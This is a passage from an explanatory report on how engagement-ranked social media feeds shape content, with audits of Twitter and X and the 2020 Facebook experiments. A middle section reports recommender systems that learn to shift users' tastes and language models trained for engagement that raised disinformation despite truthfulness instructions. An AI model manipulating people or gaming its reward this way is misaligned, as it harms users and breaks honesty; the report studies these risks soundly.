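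The rise in engagement suggests that the ranker had been showing these people too much of this content. If it had correctly estimated what they most wanted, showing them less of it should have lowered their engagement. The rise doesn't show that exposure had changed anyone's tastes, and people may respond quite differently to nudity and to insults.

The closest evidence on value conflicts is *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026), which reports that X's ranker favoured posts that clashed with users' values. The researchers think users' replies may be the reason, and the loop would produce the same pattern. A direct test would ask a random half of users to stop replying to posts they dislike, then check whether their feeds changed. Nikita Bier's admission about angry replies supports the claim that replies are the cause, since X's engineers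 could inspect the predictor responsible.

Evidence about more extreme material points the other way. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, addresses two findings that seem to conflict. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly partisan or conspiratorial content, but real people's browsing records suggest that they mostly reach extreme content in other ways, such as through links on other websites. The paper offers an explanation based on a simulation in which most people get little out of extreme content, so they ignore it when a ranker suggests it, and the ranker then suggests it less.

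The effect in the worked example would reverse if the reader reacted to only 1% of the hostile posts and 2% of the others. The hostile share would then fall from 10% to about 5% after one round. Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* likewise cites research which found that demand is the main reason people view extreme content, and a study in which only 0.4% of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels.

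These findings make it unlikely that rankers routinely lead ordinary users into extremism. They are less informative about everyday hostility, because far more people will reply to an insult against their party than watch an extremist's videos.

### Popular posts and the people who react most

One person's reactions can also change what other people see, most directly if a ranker sorts posts by overall popularity. *Disproportionate Voices* and the American survey data showed that people with strong views are unusually active, which gives them extra influence over such a ranking. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) modelled this process mathematically in *Ranking for Engagement*.

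In the model, people want to learn about something uncertain, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Most people's beliefs about it lie fairly close to the truth, and the available articles are spread around the truth in a similar way. Before clicking, a reader can see only whether an article is broadly on her side. Most readers prefer articles on their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on articles near the top of the list.

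After reading an article, some people "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. They do so only if it is close to their own belief, and people with more extreme beliefs are more likely to highlight anything. A click adds 1 to the article's popularity, and a highlight adds a further η, a weight the platform chooses. The platform then re-sorts the list by popularity for the next reader.

In the long run, the traffic to articles at a given position on the spectrum is approximately proportional to

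(1 + η × highlighting rate) × supply of such articles

If η is zero, highlights don't matter and clicks follow the supply. Suppose a moderate article has a highlighting rate of 0.02 and an extreme one a rate of 0.06. With η at 100, the terms in brackets are 1 + 2 = 3 for the moderate article and 1 + 6 = 7 for the extreme one. The extreme article's traffic relative to its supply is then more than twice the moderate article's, even though the two ratios would be equal if only clicks counted.

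In the simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the gap between what the left and right groups read from 1.8 to 2.8 on the model's scale. The average distance between the articles people read and the truth rose from 2.4 to 3.6. Engagement rose too, which is why a platform paid for engagement would choose a high η. (Germano and colleagues propose a tax on highlights to offset this incentive.)

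The effect reverses if people with moderate and extreme views are equally likely to highlight what they read. Moderates are more numerous, so their highlights push articles near the truth up the list, and a higher weight η reduces both polarisation and misinformation. Germano and colleagues think this case fits sport and entertainment, because in earlier Facebook data extreme users dominated the sharing of political news but not of lighter topics. The same η could therefore be harmful for political news but not for sport or entertainment in the same feed.

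Personalisation increases polarisation in both cases. Germano and colleagues model it by giving each side its own list and discounting the other side's clicks and highlights. Each list then fills with articles that its own side likes. The average distance from the truth barely changes, because each side mainly replaces the other side's articles that are far from the truth with equivalent articles from its own.

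### Facebook's 2018 change as a test

Facebook's 2018 change gave more weight to comments, reshares and emoji reactions, which corresponds to a higher η in the model. According to Germano and colleagues, it also reduced content and reactions from people with no direct connection to the user to 30–50% of their full value, which increased personalisation. The model therefore predicts more polarisation after the change.

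They tested this prediction with survey data from Italy and the United States, using difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. If one group's average rose by 5 points and the other's by 2, the estimated effect is 3 points. Here one group relied on the internet, particularly Facebook, for political information, and the other didn't. After the change, the internet group became significantly more likely to report extreme political positions, and its affective polarisation rose relative to the other group's.

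The estimate is reliable only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That may not be true in Italy, which held a general election in March 2018, less than two months after Facebook's announcement. People who follow politics online may have responded to the campaign differently from people who watch television.

Randomised trials on Facebook during the 2020 American election found no significant change in affective polarisation when researchers removed engagement ranking or reshares from some users' feeds. Germano and colleagues reply that those trials lasted three months and altered the feeds of a small fraction of users. Everyone else continued to react, share and write as before, so the trials couldn't measure the effects of changing the ranking for a whole population. That objection is fair, but the doubts about the survey comparison remain, and the two kinds of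 evidence are still hard to reconcile.

### Popularity rankings with human participants

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the model on people. They showed American participants lists of ten articles about the same event, two from each of five positions between extreme left and extreme right. Each article carried a left, centre or right label. Participants chose one article to read and then said whether they would like it, share it, do both or do neither. They did this for gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change.

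The first experiment, in May and June 2025, put the articles in random order for 432 people and measured how they behaved:

- Moving an article up one place made a click about 1.09 times as likely. Over a whole list, that makes the top article about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the bottom one.
- People at the two extremes chose articles matching their own position about one and a half times as often as chance would predict, and people in the centre did so about twice as often.
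- After reading, about 50% of the extreme left and 47% of the extreme right would like or share the article, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else.

In the second experiment, participants' choices reordered the lists for later participants. It involved 1,534 people and 24 separate lists, each visited about 250 times. Half the lists were ranked by clicks alone, with everyone's choices combined. The other half gave a like or share a weight of 100 and kept separate rankings for left, centre and right. The table gives the average position of each kind of article, with 1 at the top.

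| Article | Clicks only, one ranking for all | Reactions rewarded: left readers | Centre readers | Right readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Extreme right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

For right-leaning readers, extreme-right articles moved from near the bottom of the list to the top. Clicks on extreme articles from a reader's own side rose by about 20% among both left- and right-leaning readers, mostly replacing clicks on centrist news. Centre readers' choice of articles didn't change significantly. Extremism in what people read rose significantly on every topic except climate change, and the gap between left and right widened on every topic except gender policies.

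This is good evidence that the loop can work with real people, and the results closely matched the predictions of a simulation based on the first experiment. But this experiment changed the reward for reactions and the personalisation together, so only the simulations can separate their effects. In the simulations, personalisation had the larger effect on polarisation. The experiment also had only three lists for each combination of topic and ranking, too few for a significance test that treats each list as a single observation.

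The setting probably matters too, because participants had to choose one of ten labelled political articles, whereas someone on a real feed can scroll past politics. A weight of 100 is also far above the ten-to-one ratio between the weights of a reply and a like on X in August 2026, and popularity affects X's ranking only indirectly. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people chose to read and don't claim that their opinions changed.

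### Systems rewarded for future engagement

The rankers described so far optimise for a reaction to the next post or article. An engineer could instead reward a ranker for all the engagement it gets from a reader over several months, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns which bring the most reward over time. Such a ranker could increase its reward by changing what the reader likes.

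Suppose a reader sees 100 news posts a day. She reacts to 4% of sober reports and 3% of sensational ones, but after ten days of sensational news she would develop a taste for it and react to 8%. A ranker that maximises today's reactions shows her only sober reports and gets 4 reactions a day, or 120 over 30 days. Showing her only sensational news would get 3 a day for ten days and 8 a day for the next twenty, or 190 in total. A ranker that maximises the monthly total would therefore show her the sensational news she initially likes less, because doing so changes her tastes.

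This can happen without anyone programming the system to manipulate people. If the system tries both strategies during training, the one that earns 190 reactions gets the stronger reward. The result depends on how long a period the reward covers. The strategy loses 10 reactions early on and gains 4 on each later day, so it comes out ahead on the thirteenth day, and a system rewarded over a single week would not learn it.

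In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) simulated a recommender system for political news. The system learned to polarise simulated readers with its early recommendations, which made their later clicks easier to predict. The researchers had written the rules that the readers followed, including one that let recommendations polarise them. The simulation therefore shows that a standard learning method will find and exploit this effect where it exists, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in real people.

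Shortening the horizon removes this incentive, but *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) points out that even short-sighted systems can shift preferences in undesirable ways. The models of Jiang and Kalimeris describe how this could happen without any reward for changing the reader. The 2021 paper proposes estimating how a ranker would shift preferences and penalising the undesirable shifts during training. Designers would have to judge which shifts are undesirable, since people's tastes change anyway and someone may be glad that a feed got her interested in foreign news.

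On real platforms, this loop is mostly a future concern. De Pasquale and colleagues write that reinforcement learning for recommendations is still largely experimental and that few production systems use it. X's published formula has no term for how a post will change the reader.

A company could still arrive at a similar result by hand. If its engineers test many versions of a ranker and keep the one that brings users back most often after three months, they are selecting for long-term engagement and could end up choosing a version that works by changing people's tastes. It is hard to tell from outside whether this has happened, because even the company would see only that retention had improved.

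### What writers learn from their audiences

Writers have a reason to produce more of whatever attracts a large audience. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*, looked for this effect in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People whose expressions of outrage had earned more likes and shares than usual were more likely to express outrage later. In experiments on a mock platform, participants learned to choose outraged posts when the audience rewarded them, which supported a causal interpretation. Rewards had less effect in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common and people seemed to follow the local norm regardless of the response.

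Likes and shares would reward outrage even on a newest-first feed. A ranker strengthens that reward if it shows more people posts that express outrage, and how much it adds depends on how much it amplifies them.

Posts can become more hostile overall even if no author changes, because ordinary authors may quit faster than hostile ones. Suppose 10 of 100 authors are hostile, and each month 10% of the ordinary authors quit because nobody reads them, compared with 2% of the hostile ones. After a year, about 25 ordinary authors and 8 hostile ones would remain, raising the hostile share from 10% to 24%. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes engagement ranking as a selection environment, in which some messages are rewarded and the people who post learn what spreads.

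His argument also applies to experiments that find little effect on readers' opinions, since both groups read posts from a supply that years of engagement ranking have already shaped. The article is a commentary and does not measure how much ranking has changed the supply. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further and considers the influence of audience feedback on producers "by far the largest effect" of social media.

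Language models could speed up this kind of learning, because software can test thousands of drafts before publishing one, while an author who learns from likes needs months of posting to discover what works. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to write posts that would win over simulated audiences. Engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation in the posts rose by 188.6%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. A simulated audience may be easier to fool than a real one, and a large percentage increase can start from a small base.

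### Misjudging what other people think

Readers also use their feeds to judge what is normal. If 10% of the posts in a community express outrage but 30% of the posts in a member's feed do, she may conclude that her community is much angrier than it is. She may then write angrier posts to fit in, even if nobody has ever rewarded her for expressing anger.

*Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks*, by Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues, argues that people are inclined to learn from information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group, and that rankers exploit this inclination to hold their attention. As a result, such information becomes more common in feeds and misleads people about others.

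*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tested part of this argument in four studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated social network. Engagement ranking filled feeds with political posts that were moral, emotional and favourable to the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how common such posts were, and this error statistically accounted for a greater intention to post them. The studies measured what people said they would post, which is easier to shift than what they actually post.

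The researchers also tested a bridging algorithm, which favours posts that opposing groups both approve of. It reduced the moral and emotional political content, but participants then underestimated how common some of it was. A feed can therefore make people calmer about each other and still give them a wrong idea of what others think. Correcting misperceptions would require a feed representative of what people post.

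In the eight-week field trial on Bluesky around the 2024 American election, the engagement-based feed had no detectable effect on what participants posted (Northwestern University, 2026). This gives less reason to worry that readers will start writing hostile posts.

This is evidence against a quick effect of exposure on posting, at least among ordinary users. It is weaker evidence about writers who learn from rewards, because the trial changed what participants read but barely changed the audience for their own posts. Most people also post little, so a change in a few prolific writers could greatly affect the supply of posts and hardly show up in an average.

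Changes in supply would also weaken some of the remedies for the first loop. In the worked example, choosing a fifth of the feed at random held hostile posts to 50% in the long run, because only 10% of the random posts were hostile. If the hostile share of the pool rose to 24%, as in the example of the authors who give up, hostile posts would reach about 61% of the feed with the same amount of random selection, though a 15% cap would still limit them to that share.

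## How to measure what a feed amplifies

Outsiders can seldom inspect a platform's ranker, but they can audit it by comparing what it shows people with what the same people would otherwise have seen. An audit of Twitter in 2023 found more anger and political hostility in the ranked feed than in a newest-first feed. An audit of X in 2024 found that the ranker tended to promote posts expressing values that users cared about less. Both results depend on which baseline feed the researchers chose and how well they labelled the posts.

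### Steps in an audit

1. Choose a baseline feed.
2. Collect both feeds from the same users at the same time, for example with a browser extension.
3. Label the posts for whatever is at issue, such as hostility, without telling the labellers which feed each post came from.
4. Work out each user's average for each feed, subtract the baseline from the ranked feed, and average the differences over all users.
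5. Compare the labels with the judgements of several people.

Both feeds have to come from the same users because people follow different accounts. If people who enjoy political arguments mostly use the ranked feed and people who follow bakers mostly use the newest-first one, comparing the two groups would make the ranker look responsible for hostility that users had chosen themselves. The feeds also have to be collected at about the same time because a resignation or a shooting can change what everyone is posting about within an hour. Averaging within each user first means that someone with 300 political posts in her feed has no more influence on the result than someone with three.

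### What each baseline hides

The usual baseline, a newest-first feed, accounts for the user's own choices. Twitter also offered it as an alternative to the ranked feed, so the comparison was between two feeds that users could choose.

However, the accounts someone follows partly reflect what the ranker has shown her, as Smitha Milli and her co-authors point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). Suppose a ranker has shown a user combative strangers for three years, and she has followed some of them. Hostile posts now make up 20% of her newest-first feed, but would make up only 8% if she had found all her accounts without the ranker's help. If 24% of the posts in her ranked feed are hostile, an audit will report amplification by a factor of 1.2, although the ranker has tripled the share of hostile posts she sees. The baseline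 also rises when authors make their posts more hostile because ranking rewards hostility.

A ranked feed reorders posts from followed accounts and adds posts from strangers. Researchers can isolate the reordering by checking which posts from followed accounts reach the ranked feed, but they would then miss a ranker that treats those posts neutrally and adds insulting posts from strangers.

A newest-first feed also doesn't show what users would have picked post by post. Someone may follow a columnist mainly for her angry columns but have no way to ask for only those, so a ranker that promotes them gives him what he would have chosen. Milli and colleagues therefore also asked users which tweets they wanted to see and used the answers as another baseline. Those answers have the usual problems of survey data, and a feed that pleases every user could still harm relations between groups.

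### Checking the labels

People often disagree about what a post expresses. For *Whose Values?* (2025), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly 5,211 posts from X expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values, on a scale from 0 to 6, with about six people rating each post. One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. Its raters all thought it strongly expressed concern for equality, and none thought it expressed tradition, but they disagreed substantially about humility.

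The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows how closely one person's ratings of a post matched ratings from other sources.

| Source of the other ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a language model, without extra training | 0.17 |
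| Another person | 0.20 |
| The average of the other people who rated the post | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o after training on posts that people agreed about | 0.29 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | 0.33 |

For the last of these, each person answered 25 questions about posts that had divided people in an earlier study, and a statistical model used the answers to predict how that person would read other posts.

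All of these correlations are low, partly because the measure is strict. If one person finds only a trace of tradition in a post and another finds only a trace of security, the correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree on 17 of the 19 values. On a simpler measure, the trained model was a better guide to what people in general would see in a post than one randomly chosen person. Its ratings were on average 0.76 points away from the group's view, whereas an individual's were 1.11 points away from the other raters' average.

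Some labelling mistakes distort an audit more than others. Suppose a ranker raises the number of insults from 4 to 10 in every 100 posts, a ratio of 2.5. If the labeller misses half the insults in each feed, it will count 2 and 5, and the ratio will still be 2.5. If it finds every insult but also flags 5% of harmless posts, it will count 8.8 and 14.5, and the ratio will drop to about 1.6. Mistakes that mostly affect one feed are worse. For example, a labeller that can't recognise sarcasm will give a misleading result if the ranker favours sarcastic posts.

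*Whose Values?* also found that, for eight of the 19 values, how much people cared about a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. The researchers suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. Labels adjusted to each user may therefore make her feeds look closer to her own values than they would look to other people. Because this affects both of her feeds, it should distort a comparison between them less than it distorts the figure for either one.

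### Anger and hostility on Twitter in 2023

Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023. They recruited participants from a crowd-working site, and each used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets, shown in random order. They could take part once in each of four periods, which produced 1,730 usable sets of answers. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

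For every tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how much the tweet made them feel each emotion. If they considered it political, they also said where it fell between far left and far right, whether it expressed hostility towards the opposite side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on each side. A tweet's partisanship was its distance from the centre. Non-political tweets counted as zero on all the political measures.

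| Measure | Newest-first feed | Ranked feed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 SD |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 SD |
| Reader's anger | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 SD |
| Partisanship | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.24 SD |
| Share of tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 SD |
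| Reader's feelings about their own side | 0.06 | 0.07 | +0.08 SD |

The standard deviations here describe how much users' averages varied in the newest-first feed. For hostility, one standard deviation was about 13 percentage points, so an effect of 0.24 SD is a rise of about 3 points. Someone who read a hundred tweets would see about 12 hostile ones in the ranked feed and 8 or 9 in the newest-first feed. The same difference is a relative increase of more than a third, which sounds much more alarming.

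The difference would probably have been larger if the feeds hadn't overlapped. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets in each feed appeared in both, so the remaining seven or eight accounted for the whole effect.

Anger increased the most in the ranked feed. The people who wrote its posts also seemed sadder and more anxious, but not significantly happier. Readers reported more of all four emotions, including happiness. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, since companies test their rankers for whether people come back. But a feed that makes people both angrier and happier than a newest-first list could well keep them coming back.

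The researchers checked the participants' judgements by asking GPT-4 the same questions about the tweets' content, and got qualitatively similar results. GPT-4 couldn't see images or linked pages, and participants may have misjudged authors whose politics they disliked. These weaknesses are quite different, so the agreement is reassuring.

The participants were not typical of Twitter's users. About 77% leaned left, and 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. Still, tweets from the ranked feed made both left- and right-leaning participants feel worse about the other side. Participants reported these feelings straight after reading each tweet, and the feelings may not have lasted.

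### What the same users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for each tweet they rated, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall (by 0.06 SD), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the newest-first feed (by 0.18 SD). On a scale where "yes" is 1, "indifferent" is 0 and "no" is −1, political tweets averaged 0.52 in the newest-first feed and 0.47 in the ranked feed, so participants still wanted more of the ranked feed's political tweets than they rejected.

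Twitter had a great deal of data on these users' behaviour, yet by their own account its ranker did worse on political tweets than a list sorted by time. They didn't hate what Twitter chose for them, but this result is hard to explain if engagement is a good guide to what people want to see.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each participant, they took the roughly twenty tweets that person had rated, scored them by the person's answers and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness. However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side, and the drop in partisanship came mainly from removing tweets by the other side. A Democrat would have seen fewer tweets from Republicans insulting Democrats, but about as many from Democrats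 insulting Republicans. The simulated feed and Twitter's ranked feed did not differ significantly in their effect on how participants felt about either side.

The simulation had very few tweets to choose from, and the engagement ranker had selected about half of them. Participants might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more. Because participants could give only three answers, many tweets also tied, and the researchers broke the ties at random. If someone says yes to 14 of 20 tweets, chance determines which ten of those she sees. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead, the feed was far less hostile than either original feed and didn't increase exposure to the participant's own side. A platform could use the same rule without overruling anyone's stated preferences.

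### Values on X in 2024

In their later audit, Epstein and colleagues asked whether X promotes the values its users hold. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and collected each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds through a browser extension. They labelled the posts with the trained, personalised model from their study of raters.

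The researchers then estimated how the values expressed in a post from a followed account were related to its promotion into the "For You" feed. Posts that express tradition often express security too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of 19 overlapping values. They therefore combined the values into four composite scores, which captured about 90% of the variation, and used the results for these scores to calculate an estimate for each value.

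Schwartz sorts values into four broad groups, and X treated the groups differently. In the estimates below, a positive number means X promoted posts expressing a group's values, and a negative number means it demoted those posts.

| Group of values | Examples | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Tradition, following rules, security | +0.133 |
| Openness to change | Independent thought, novelty | +0.034 |
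| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, equality, protecting nature | −0.054 |

Of the individual values, X amplified posts about rule-following, societal security and tradition the most, and demoted posts about others, including caring and dependability.

The researchers then compared these results with users' values, but accounts of the study differ on how they identified those values. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* says they looked at the values in users' own posts, whereas Stanford HAI says users filled in a survey. The paper refers throughout to users' "self-stated values", which fits the survey and not the posts.

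For each user, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the importance she gave each value and how much X amplified it. Suppose there were only four values and a user ranked them caring, tradition, independence and power, while X promoted tradition most, then independence, power and caring. The formula for n values is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

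Caring differs by three places and each of the other values by one, so the squared differences sum to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and ρ = 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. The correlation is negative because X ranked the user's favourite value last, even though it kept the other three in her preferred order.

The actual correlation between users' values and those X's ranker favoured averaged −0.15, a weak clash. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. By contrast, the values expressed by the accounts people followed had a correlation of +0.30 with their own, with no difference between the parties. Users had guessed that X favoured their values slightly, with average correlations of +0.16 for Republicans and +0.03 for Democrats, so both groups overestimated how well the ranker matched their values.

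A preregistered replication again found that the content X amplifies clashes with Democrats' values (−0.20), but found that it slightly matches Republicans' (+0.04). The difference between the parties is therefore better supported than the claim that X works against everyone's values. Fast Company Middle East reported that the content X amplifies is over four times more misaligned for Democrats than for Republicans. That ratio depends on dividing by a number close to zero, and it is meaningless for the replication's figures because they have opposite signs.

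### Whether replies explain the clash

Epstein and colleagues suspect that the cause is replies. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. For likes, the average correlation was 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans, and for reposts it was higher still. For replies it was only 0.06 among Republicans, and among Democrats it was −0.07. (Stanford HAI's article says that people engage more with content they disagree with, which is the opposite of what the study found for likes and reposts.)

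Replies made up 6.8% of interactions. If all the other interactions were likes, replies would make up about 66% of the weighted total at the 27-to-one ratio in Twitter's 2023 weights, and about 42% at the ten-to-one ratio in X's August 2026 weights.

This makes the explanation plausible, but a rough calculation suggests that it is incomplete. If likes supply 34% of what the ranker learns about a Democrat and replies supply 66%, the combined correlation is about

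0.34 × 0.25 + 0.66 × (−0.07) = 0.04

For Republicans the same sum gives about 0.11. A ranker that reproduced these weighted reactions would be close to neutral for Democrats, well short of the −0.23 in the audit. Correlations don't combine exactly this way, and a feedback loop could push the feed further than the initial reactions would. Still, something besides replies may be contributing.

The evidence on replies is also thin. The researchers had labels for 961 reactions from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies, spread over both parties. They took the 27-fold weight from code published more than a year before they collected the feeds. They also had to infer from the promoted posts what the ranker had learned. Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational, and the researchers call for a causal test with more data. X's account of its reply predictor supports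 the general idea, but not the size of the effect.

### Other explanations for the party gap

A ranker could conflict with people's values even if it had learned nothing about them individually. Suppose X boosted posts about tradition and rules equally in everyone's feed. This would suit people who care most about tradition and rules, and annoy people who value caring for others most.

X users seem more likely to prioritise equality and caring than tradition and following rules. In an experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 141 users filled in a values questionnaire, and each then compared feeds ranked by four of the values they had rated highest. Equality was among the four for 55 users and caring for 39, but tradition for only 17 and following rules for only 16. A uniform boost for tradition and rules would therefore go against most people's priorities. The security of society, which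 X also promoted, was more popular and was among the four for 45 users. If Republicans care more about tradition and security than Democrats do, the same boost would also produce the party gap, even if members of both parties replied to the same kinds of posts.

Some of the findings by Epstein and colleagues fit this explanation. The posts that got the most likes, reposts and replies across X expressed values closer to those of Republicans. The researchers say their results agree with earlier evidence that X amplifies conservative content, citing Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), among others. Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might argue more with posts they dislike, but said he didn't want to speculate too much.

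A post's topic could also matter. The researchers collected the feeds during a presidential campaign, when many posts about borders and crime would have expressed concern for security. If X promoted campaign news because people reacted to it, security would look like an amplified value even if the ranker's predictions had nothing to do with values.

Comparing users within each party would help separate these explanations. If X learns from each person's replies, Democrats who often reply to posts that clash with their values should have more such posts in their feeds than Democrats who rarely do. If X boosts such posts equally for everyone, the two groups' feeds should differ much less.

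### Tradition or pleasure?

An earlier study seems to contradict the finding that X favours tradition, rules and security. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues analysed the "For You" feeds of 47 users in 2025 and found that the strongest values were hedonism (the pursuit of pleasure) and stimulation (excitement and novelty). These are nearly opposite tradition and security on Schwartz's circle.

Accounting for the baseline removes most of the conflict. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured how strongly each value appeared in the ranked feed, without comparing that feed with another. They scored each post from 0 to 6 for each value, divided the score by a number that increased down the page, and added up the results. With this weighting, the third post counted half as much as the first, and the seventh counted a third as much.

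Suppose 30% of the posts from followed accounts express pleasure and 4% express tradition, while in the ranked feed 27% express pleasure and 6% express tradition. The ranker has reduced pleasure's share and increased tradition's by half. A study of the ranked feed alone would still put pleasure first, because it is by far the more common value there. This is how both studies could be right about X.

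Another difference is that the 2025 feeds included posts from strangers, whereas the 2024 audit estimated amplification only among posts from followed accounts. X may also have changed its ranker between the studies.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that engagement ranking favours individual values over social ones. Without a baseline, it can't show that, because people may simply post a lot about having fun. The 2024 audit offers some support at the broadest level, with an estimate of 0.023 for individual values and 0.002 for collective ones. But the figure for individual values averages opposite effects, since X promoted openness to change and demoted self-enhancement.

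The 2025 ranking also calls for caution because its labels were among the least reliable for the two values that came out on top. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used GPT-4o without the extra training on human ratings. It matched the group's view at least as well as an individual person did for 16 of the 19 values, but not for achievement, stimulation or hedonism.

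## How to test whether a feed changes attitudes

An audit measures what a feed contains, which may or may not change its readers' attitudes. The 2023 audit of Twitter also recorded how people felt, but only right after they read each tweet. Someone angered by a tweet may still rate the other party just as she did before, and *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* acknowledges that the lasting effects on attitudes are unclear.

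Researchers can test whether a feed changes attitudes by assigning people to feeds at random, so that the groups differ at the outset only by chance. Surveying people who already use different feeds isn't enough, because they differ in other ways too. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found that X users who had chosen the newest-first feed were more likely than the rest to have a college education (63% against 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). If such people also disliked the other party more, their feed might not be the cause.

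### Decisions that shape the answer

Researchers have to decide which feed participants start with. Most users of large platforms already have a ranked feed, so the easiest experiment is to take it away from half the participants. That measures the effect of removing the ranker, which may be much smaller than the effect of introducing it. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares this to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. They would forget very little, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing.

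The length of an experiment can change the direction of the result. In an example from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, long-term smokers who stop for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, while the health benefits take much longer to appear.

Some participants will also switch back to the feed they prefer. Suppose a ranked feed raises an attitude score by 5 points, and 15% of each group use the other group's feed throughout. Then 85% of one group and 15% of the other use the ranked feed, and the groups' averages differ by (0.85 − 0.15) × 5 = 3.5 points. Researchers usually report this diluted figure, called the intention-to-treat effect, because leaving out the people who didn't comply would undo the randomisation.

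The choice of outcomes also matters, because a feed could change which issues someone considers urgent without changing how she feels about her opponents. If a feed has no effect, researchers who test twenty outcomes should still expect about one to look statistically significant by chance, which is a good reason to register the main outcomes in advance.

Finally, the experiment needs enough people. With n people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between them is roughly

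1.96 × √(2/n) standard deviations

The margin of error is 0.11 SD for groups of 600 and 0.026 SD for groups of 11,700. Adjusting for the answers people gave before the experiment narrows it further. A report of "no significant effect" means little without this margin, because a small experiment can easily miss an effect that a large one would find.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

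The best-known experiments took place around the 2020 American presidential election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to alter the feeds of consenting users. In the main comparison, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some people from the ranked feed to a newest-first feed for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). About 23,000 people took part on Facebook.

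People who lost the ranked feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes, including affective polarisation, did not measurably change. The effects of these content changes could have partly cancelled out, since seeing more politics might make people dislike the other side more, while seeing less incivility might make them dislike it less.

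In another of the experiments, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tested whether hearing mostly from their own side polarises people (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). The study included 23,377 Facebook users. From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers left the feed unchanged for some users and, for the rest, pushed down everything from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's politics.

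| Share of what participants saw | Usual feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources from the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil content | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Sources that repeatedly posted misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

None of the eight main attitude measures changed significantly, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each. For affective polarisation, the smallest effect they could reliably detect in their sample was 0.019 SD. They also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with more extreme politics, and none of the 272 results was significant.

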